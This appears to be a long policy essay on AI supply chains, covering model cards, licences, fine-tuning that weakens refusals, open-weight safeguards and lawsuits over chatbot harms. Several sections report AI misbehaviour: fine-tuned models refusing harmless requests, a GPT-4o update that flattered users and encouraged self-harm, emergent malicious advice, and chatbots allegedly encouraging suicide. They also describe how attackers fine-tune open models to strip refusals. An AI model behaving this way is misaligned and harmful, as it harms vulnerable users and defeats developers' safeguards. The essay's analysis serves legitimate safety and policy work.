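| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety content is less reassuring than it looks, because Chae and colleagues measured such content by searching for keywords. Their list follows the risk categories in a US government framework and includes some ordinary words. A developer who advertises a model's "coding capabilities" would be counted under both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models. The sentence "This model assumes that every patient is an adult" contains none of the keywords, though the hospital needs that information. A keyword count also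 can't distinguish a vague warning from a test result, or show whether either is true.

According to Chae and colleagues, developers often warn in the cards that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested, which failures they saw or what kind of prompt defeats the safeguards. A hospital using the model can do very little with such a warning.

Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs. They often train one model on another's answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's tendencies, including what it refuses to do. Even if the hospital had read that one model assumes patients are adults, it would have no reason to suspect the same of another company's model trained on the first model's answers.

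Chae and colleagues found no sign that more popular models have better documentation, though we might expect more people to notice the gaps and complain. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords (R² below 0.01). The developer's identity mattered more. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more keywords than those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. But all 500 models were among the most popular on a site that hosts well over a million, so the study does not compare popular models with obscure ones. Its results also have the weaknesses of any keyword count.

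### Whether a use policy binds anyone

An acceptable use policy could partly make up for a thin model card by telling deployers what not to do. Meta includes its policy for Llama in the licence. Google publishes a separate policy for its Gemma models and refers to it in their model cards. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and the model cards do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore left Qwen out of their count. Including its 96 models would have raised the share of models with a use policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

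Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may never learn that Alibaba's policy exists, and would have a good argument for ignoring it even if they did. A permissive licence is a one-sided grant of permission, so it takes effect without the user's agreement, but a policy that restricts users generally needs it. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, when users had no real notice of them.

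The licence may also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights, and its conditions for passing the work on do not ban any uses. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for a separate policy, and that the licence would often override one. A company that relied on the licence could fairly say that Alibaba had permitted a use that the policy bans.

Putting the policy inside the licence avoids that contradiction, but the developer may be unable to enforce the licence through copyright. Open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and copyright requires a human author. The courts have not settled whether it covers model weights, which a computer produces during training. If it does not, the developer might still have a contract claim against a user who accepted the terms and then broke them.

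Even a binding policy is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. The allegations don't establish how useful Llama was, but if they are true, the licence failed to prevent a use it prohibited. Meta could terminate the licence but could not recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them.

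A hosting site can sometimes enforce licence terms when the developer cannot. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Removal stops new downloads from the site but does not affect existing copies. It also depends on the host being willing to act, and as of November 2023 the site's public list of government and industry takedown requests had only ten entries.

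A clear use policy can still guide honest deployers. A hospital's lawyers, for example, will probably read the licence and follow it whether or not a court would enforce it. The policy will do much less to stop a fraudster, and it can't help an honest deployer who never sees it. Most models have no such rule in their licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face have licences that restrict how the model may be used, compared with 61.5% that have ordinary open-source licences.

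### Terms that disappear on the way to an application

Licence terms can also get lost after the developer has stated them properly. People often fine-tune a model and upload the result under a new licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced such changes across two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to move from restrictive to permissive. It ordered the licences from those that tend to appear on original models to those that tend to replace them. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, including versions of the Gemma and Llama licences. A fine-tuner generally can't grant rights that the original developer withheld, so the next company may believe it has permissions that it lacks.

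Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed the terms one step further, into finished software. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models and checked that each program ran the model, which gave them about 136,000 software projects. The projects kept licences written specifically for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model, in only 0.4% of cases. Most of the projects had permissive licences instead.

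Jewitt and colleagues conclude that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project violate the model's licence. That figure depends heavily on how they define a violation, as they show by applying two other sets of rules to the same links.

| Rules for deciding whether two licences conflict | Links in conflict |
|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues' own, which cover machine-learning licences | 35.5% |
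| The European Commission's licensing tool | 3.2% |
| An earlier academic study | 1.1% |

The older rules were written for conventional software, so they don't cover restrictions that appear only in machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues treat those licences as requiring an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. In 109,214 of the 128,568 violations they found, the upstream licence was a machine-learning licence and the downstream one was permissive. If these were not counted as violations, the rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%.

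Some of these projects may have done nothing wrong. A program can fetch a model from Hugging Face when someone runs it, without including any weights, and its author might reasonably think that an MIT licence on the code makes no claim about the model. The 35.5% is therefore a doubtful measure of lawbreaking. The 0.4% is still worrying, because a company that adopts one of these programs sees a licence allowing almost anything and will learn of the model's restrictions only if it looks up the model separately.

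The omission is often easy to repair. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. The rest could not be resolved this way, for example because the model's developer had forbidden commercial use.

### Why explanations get worse along a chain

Information can also lose accuracy even when every company passes it on in good faith. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a hiring tool as an example. One company's model reads scanned CVs, another extracts the relevant text, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and the employer's tool makes a recommendation. If the law requires the employer to explain each rejection, it has to combine the other companies' explanations with its own, because it can't inspect their models.

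The explanations in the study are numerical. A company changes an input slightly many times, watches how the output moves, and estimates how much each feature contributed. Because it can only try a limited number of changes, each estimate contains some error. Combining the estimates means multiplying them together, so an early error passes through every later step. Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared error after d models, which in simplified notation is:

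Error ≤ aᵈ⁻¹e + b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ⁻²)

Here e is the error in the first company's explanation, and b reflects the error each later company adds. The factor a depends on how strongly each model reacts to changes in its input and on how noisy the estimates are. With a single model, the limit is e. The table sets e and b to 1 and uses two invented values of a.

| Models in the chain | Limit if a = 2 | Limit if a = 0.5 |
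|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.88 |

Hopkins and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and show that errors can reach the limit. But as the last column shows, the growth is exponential only when a is greater than 1, and the error levels off if each model dampens changes in its input.

They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. Each of 50 trials used 100 inputs with 12 features and compared two explanations for each input. One came from someone with access to every model, and the other combined what each company would have passed on. The two agreed less as the chain got longer and as more models fed into each step. A rejected candidate who followed the combined explanation would have started with somewhat different changes and had to change more to get a different result.

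The employer could avoid the problem by testing the whole chain itself, but it would have to pay for the queries, and a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of them to each model. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who require explanations should either limit the length of the chain or demand more accurate explanations from companies upstream.

They think their result is a reason to be careful with any kind of information, but that claim is broader than what they proved. A written warning does not pick up a small error each time it is passed on. Five companies could copy "assumes that every patient is an adult" from one model card to the next without changing a word. A warning is more likely to fail because somebody leaves it out, or because a fine-tuner changes the model and the old card no longer describes it. This is why Chae and colleagues want fine-tuners to update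 the card and repeat the safety tests.

A second result shows why a fine-tuner needs to know about choices made upstream. Suppose a developer has trained a model to treat men and women alike, and a recruitment company fine-tunes it. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the company can undo the developer's constraint, but that doing so can make it harder to achieve another kind of fairness, such as between age groups, without losing performance. A company that doesn't know about the original constraint might waste a lot of time looking for the cause in its own data.

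### Seeing past the next company

Both failures are hard to notice because of the accountability horizon, the limit of what a company can see of its chain. Cobbe and colleagues observe that this limit also affects what companies write down. A developer that doesn't know who will use its model, or for what, can't know which facts those people will later ask for, so it may not record them.

Better model cards only partly solve this, since each card describes one component and some problems come from the connections between components. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuner who trains a model on a dataset without knowing that it overlaps with the original model's training data. The finished model may then be overconfident about the material it was trained on twice, and the fine-tuner has no reason to check for this.

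Cobbe and colleagues suggest that developers ask new customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks must, and that companies track how data flows between them. They concede that checking customers and monitoring use would reveal only one or two more steps in the supply chain. European data protection law has a similar limit. It gives people a right to know who received their data, but it lets a company that doesn't know name only the categories of recipient.

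Outsiders can sometimes see more of the AI supply chain than the companies in it. Cen and colleagues built their November 2026 map of the chain by starting with 36 model developers, searching the web month by month from November 2022, and using a language model to extract relationships from the documents. The map shows that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and Cen and colleagues can trace connections like this in seconds. They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Four of the others had sources they could not check, and one had the wrong status.

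The map is most detailed around the large developers, where the horizon is the smallest problem. More than half of its roughly 9,700 organisations appear in fewer than three records. It also omits private deals, so readers could not use it to find out whose model Intercom started from when it built Apex. Even if a retailer learned that developer's name, it would still not know what the developer had told Intercom about the model's faults.

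### What the developers of closed models disclose

A company that buys API access at least knows whom to ask for information. An annual index of public disclosures gives the best comparison of what it can learn before asking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Eight of the companies offered their main model only through an API.

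| Subject of the items | Items | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0–34 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5–28 |
| What happens downstream | 36 | 17.8 | 7–33 |

Companies did best on the downstream items, but the average company disclosed about half of them. Some of these items would help a deployer directly, such as recommended defences against attacks, guidance on responsible use, and how the company enforces its use policy. Others mainly serve the public, such as the model's largest government contracts and the company's protection for whistleblowers. A company could therefore get a respectable downstream score while giving deployers very little. A company that does badly on the index could also be sending its customers excellent documents in private. EU law now requires some of this private disclosure.

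Companies' average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop overstates any decline, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, made others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Some of the decline was still real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. This affects anyone who chooses a model by its test scores. For example, a hospital comparing two models on a medical exam can't tell whether the higher-scoring one is better at medicine or was trained on more of the questions.

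The three highest scorers, IBM (which disclosed 95 of the 100 items), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that business customers may get documentation by demanding it, even though Chae and colleagues found that large numbers of downloads do not lead developers to provide it. But all three companies also prepared their own reports for the index, and companies that did so scored higher partly because they did. Amazon has a similar business focus and also submitted a report, but it scored in the middle group with OpenAI and Google.

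Deployers also need to know what goes wrong after a model is released. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed 13 model providers and found that the leading companies had made moderate progress over the previous year in reporting incidents and violations of their policies, while the others had made limited progress. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, but it is still unknown how common other misuse is. If one hospital discovers that a model recommends adult doses for children, other hospitals using the same model may have to discover the error themselves.

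### A trial of better documentation

These studies measure what developers write, or whether their terms survive. None shows whether deployers would behave differently if the documents were better. Chae and colleagues propose a longer "safety card" on which developers would state which models influenced theirs, how their own model responded to different kinds of harmful request, and what they had not tested. They acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform consumers, but reply that people who build software with AI models are more expert. That is plausible for a company that fine-tunes models but less so for a retailer installing a chatbot.

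Researchers could test whether a clear warning helps by asking teams of programmers to build the same medicine-dosing app from the same model, which assumes that every patient is an adult. Half the teams would get an ordinary model card, and the other half would get one with a clear warning about this assumption and a suggested test. The researchers would record how many teams tried the app on children's cases, then measure how often each finished app gave a dangerous dose. If the warning raised the share of teams that ran the test from 30% to 50%, about 93 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could get the same warning on page 12 of a long safety card, to see whether extra detail makes teams miss it.

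If the warning made the apps safer, developers could delegate this kind of task with little effort and would have little excuse for leaving such warnings out. If teams read the warning and built equally dangerous apps, there would be a stronger case for making the developer fix the model. Either result would apply better to programmers in a study than to a busy company with a deadline, so researchers would also need to follow real products. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing rates of misuse over time between well-documented and poorly documented models, although they expect cause and effect to be hard to separate. Careful developers may both write better cards and build safer models.

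It is legally unclear whether copyright protects model weights, and whether a policy like Alibaba's binds someone who downloaded the model under Apache 2.0. A court could decide either question, but Alibaba could resolve much of the second sooner by putting its policy in the licence and mentioning it in every model card.

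## Can downstream parties keep safeguards working, and do they?

Good documentation helps only if the companies that receive a model can act on it. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and releasing a model's weights does not transfer the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. Deployers can replace some of the missing protections, but few of the most prominent ones publish evidence that they have tested the result.

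### Losing refusals by accident

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Suppose a software company then fine-tunes the model to summarise job applications. Each training step adjusts the weights to make good summaries more likely. None of the examples calls for a refusal, so nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse, and an adjustment that improves the summaries may weaken it.

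*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies, including one by Qi and colleagues (2023), in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic text can't prevent this, because the examples contain none. Narrow training can also affect behavior in other areas. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

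More recently, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face with the original models, using 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests. The table gives the average change in points on a 100-point scale. A negative number means the fine-tuned models did worse.

| Original model | Fine-tuned models | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
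|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

Fine-tuning did not make every model less safe. The larger Llama models became slightly better at resisting harmful requests in general but much worse at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. A company that ran only the general tests would have missed the decline. The small Qwen models began refusing far more harmless requests, which is also a serious fault in a product meant to help customers.

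The 4.9-point drop for the smallest Llama models overstates how much safety people lose by accident. Han and Takahashi included a version of Llama that nobody had fine-tuned and that its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. Without that model, the drop is about 3.1 points, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from a single model. They also included some models whose makers had weakened the refusals on purpose.

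The scores are noisy, too. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models by hand, so we can't use their averages to estimate how common the problem is across Hugging Face.

Even so, a fine-tuner can't rely on the original developer's safety results. It also can't predict the damage from the kind of task it is training for, since models fine-tuned for similar purposes scored very differently. It therefore has to test its own version. Many companies could do this with the public tests that Han and Takahashi used, provided they know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

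### Protections that stay on the developer's servers

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads a model gets them. Most other safeguards around a commercial model are separate software or work done by the developer's staff. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and checks on who the customer is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but that anyone running the model can easily turn them off.

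The developer also loses the ability to undo a mistake. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues say people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

A company that runs its own copy of gpt-oss therefore has a lot of safeguards to replace. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI protects its own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then checks it against a detailed policy. In some launches, this reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

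OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of that reasoning model. A deployer gives it a written policy and a piece of text, and it returns a decision with its reasoning. A children's hospital could write a policy that flags any answer recommending a dose without mentioning the child's weight. If the policy flagged too many harmless answers, the hospital could rewrite it without retraining the model.

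In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard was better than the much larger GPT-5 Thinking at applying several policies at once. On ToxicChat, a public test based on real chatbot conversations, it was slightly worse than both GPT-5 Thinking and OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to check all content.

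These results suggest that an honest deployer can replace the classifier fairly well. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also released safety classifiers, so the deployer has some choice. But it still has to write a good policy, pay to run the classifier and decide what to do with flagged answers. It also sees only its own users, whereas OpenAI can look for patterns across all the companies that use its API.

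OpenAI can't check whether a company that downloads gpt-oss uses any classifier, and someone who wants to misuse the model won't install one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by applying it before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out text that might help someone understand biological threats. The strictest filter removed the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents among them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered text.

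O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas defences that developers add after training typically fail within several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the claim, drawn from this comparison, that filtering works more than ten times as well as those defences.

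This is probably because defences added later mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the model, so a little more training can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the material from scratch.

A smaller experiment in the same study matters more for ordinary companies. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for harmless business data. The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not increase, but the best of the later defences quickly stopped working. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own documents would probably not undo the filtering by accident.

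The experiment was narrow. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than commercial models of the same size. The tests covered biology related to weapons but did not measure whether anyone could make a weapon. Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, as a search tool might.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without making models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not a general willingness to be offensive or go along with a bad request. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering could help prevent hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

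Ten thousand steps is also not much training for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of a model's biology data does little to reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Perhaps half of the data was still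 enough to learn from, although other differences between the models may have affected the comparison.

### Testing for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also describe how they made the deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss that the company tested before release. Using the larger gpt-oss model, they played the role of an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million but lacks the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

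They first trained the model not to refuse requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it remained as capable as before. They also trained it to perform as well as possible in hacking competitions and, with a web browser, in biology.

| Tests | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Worse on all but one, where it was one point ahead | Generally the best, though often by very little |
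| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its threshold for high risk in both areas. On the hardest hacking tests, which simulate attacks on whole networks, no model succeeded without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

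Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have brought out the model's full capability, because they used limited training data and fairly simple tools. They also did not give the rival open models the same treatment, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A more lasting problem is that the study used the methods of August 2025, and copies of gpt-oss will still be available when attackers have better ones.

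Few other developers appear to have made this assessment. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded open model families released in 2025.

| Safety measure | Families whose reports mention it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing what happens when someone alters the model | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist harmful alteration | 0 |
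| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to identify the model or trace its copies | 0 |

A developer may take a measure without reporting it, and some of the six mentions concern data used late in training, which is probably less useful. The last two rows are still striking. A developer that offered its model through an API for a few months before publishing the weights could watch for unexpected misuse while it could still decide not to publish them. This would delay publication but would need no new research.

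### What the makers of agents publish

Deployers could do a lot to make up for weaknesses in the models they receive, but there is little public evidence that they do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found outside testing for just three.

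The four evaluated agents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. No company that had built an agent on someone else's model had published an evaluation of the finished product, although the argument for giving safety work to deployers assumes that deployers are the ones who understand that product.

Almost all of the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If one of those models gets worse at refusing dangerous requests, the problem may affect many products at once. This concentration also lets testers learn about much of the market by studying a few models, but they would still miss problems that come from an agent's tools, its memory or how much it may do without permission.

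Companies that sell software for building agents often pass safety work on to their own customers. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer optional guardrails and have little public documentation of built-in protection. HubSpot's Breeze requires a person to approve an agent's actions by default, but its customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval.

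Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so some companies may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also chose prominent agents, most of which run on closed models, so their results reveal very little about how small companies maintain open models they have downloaded.

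Some people who alter open models have no intention of keeping the safeguards, and guidance for deployers would not stop them. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

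### A dispute over election answers

Even when a developer runs the model itself, its customers may not get every safeguard. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The figure was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

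Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did some of their testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary web version.

If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a voting guide on Claude through the same interface may also be missing safeguards, and its users could not tell. If the testers are right, the safeguards were working and Claude still gave many wrong answers, so the main problem lies with Anthropic.

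Web search may be a relevant safeguard because a model's training data can be months out of date. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms, respectively. However, a model can search the web and still give a wrong answer. A deployer also has to make search available in its own product.

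Some protections are part of a product rather than the model. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT includes voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials. A company that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model may not get this information.

Meta made a similar distinction in 2024, after its Llama 2 model did badly in an earlier election test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a spokesman called Llama 2 "a model for developers" and said the public would use Meta AI, which mostly sent people to official sources. When asked what developers should do about election questions, he pointed to Meta's guide to responsible use, which did not mention elections.

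Meta deflected by leaving the task to downstream developers without telling them how to do it. An AI developer could easily do better by listing the safeguards in its own app that API customers don't receive and explaining how to add each one. Customers could then run the same election questions through their finished products before launch.

### The work that nobody does well

Only the developer can filter the original training data or withhold a model after a worst-case test, so nobody will do these tasks if the developer leaves them to its customers.

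Only the deployer, or a tester it gives access to, can check the finished product with its real instructions, data and tools. The deployer also decides when an agent needs human approval. If it has fine-tuned the model, it has to repeat the safety tests, because the developer may never see the new version. Hospitals and retailers can do much of this with existing tools, but a small business may need its supplier to provide the tests.

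No system exists for evaluating the enormous number of altered models in circulation before they are used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer's safety tests cover one particular model, which other people can turn into many versions that would have failed those tests. But when a customer alters a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer can detect harmful changes and withdraw access.

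Casper and colleagues list this as one of 16 unsolved problems. Testing altered models is expensive, and researchers haven't agreed on which alterations to test. Altered copies are also difficult to find. Developers can put a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour, but current marks may disappear when someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it or merges it with another. Existing methods would need millions of comparisons to work out which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others. A developer that discovered a serious flaw in an open model would therefore struggle to warn everyone using a version of it.

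Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could run a standard set of safety tests on their most popular fine-tuned models and publish the scores next to the download button. This would warn a company that was about to build a product on a model that had lost its refusals by accident. It wouldn't stop people who want a model without refusals, and might even help them find one.

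## Who has answered for harm

Courts have rarely had to decide which company, if any, should have prevented an injury after an AI safeguard failed. In most of the prominent lawsuits, the developer also runs the product, as OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so it can't blame a separate deployer and has often blamed the user instead.

### Blaming the user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide from Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

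The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn about it. It brings each claim under both strict liability and negligence. Only the negligence claims would require the family to prove that OpenAI was careless.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). To the extent that anything caused the harm, OpenAI attributed it to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted by Futurism. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which forbade users to ask for advice about self-harm. According to TechSpot,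 the company also cited a clause against treating ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to "find fault in everyone else". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* also quotes him as claiming that OpenAI had twice changed the model's rules so that it would engage in discussions of self-harm, and that the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts for context.

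The argument about terms seems weak. American product law generally requires manufacturers to guard against misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI foresaw this misuse, since it had banned it and had built ChatGPT to refer people to help. The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but they also suggest that its system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. The ban deflects responsibility for safety by leaving a suicidal teenager to protect himself, although OpenAI could monitor the conversation and end it.

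OpenAI has a better argument about causation. If Adam had been at serious risk for years, a jury might doubt that a safer chatbot would have saved him. But under California law, a defendant's conduct generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one.

No jury appears to have considered any of this yet. In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* of February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case against OpenAI with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding.

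### Victims who never agreed to anything

The argument about terms doesn't work against people who never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let the suit brought for his estate continue. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it because the family was also suing in state court. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable for the deaths.

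In a separate lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026), the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

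This defence depends on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's monitoring could have detected. If his questions looked ordinary, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context supports OpenAI. But judging OpenAI only by what it knew would reward companies that don't monitor, as Reed and colleagues warned, so the court could ask what OpenAI should have noticed, given the monitoring it already did. A broad duty to warn would have drawbacks too, because companies would have to read more private conversations and would report people who were never going to hurt anyone.

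### Google as the maker of a component

One case tested whether a technology supplier can be liable for another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked.

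In its motion to dismiss, reproduced in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars such claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech. Google said it was an entirely separate company that had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those against Google. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if Garcia's allegations were true.

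Under American law, the maker of a component can usually be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product, and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed its technology and helped integrate its models into Character.AI.

The rule on integration gives developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive not to help customers adapt their models. A developer that sends engineers to help a hospital may take on more legal risk than one that supplies only API access and a disclaimer, although the engineers would probably make patients safer. Courts could reduce this incentive by also holding developers liable for failing to warn about flaws they know of, whether or not they helped with the integration.

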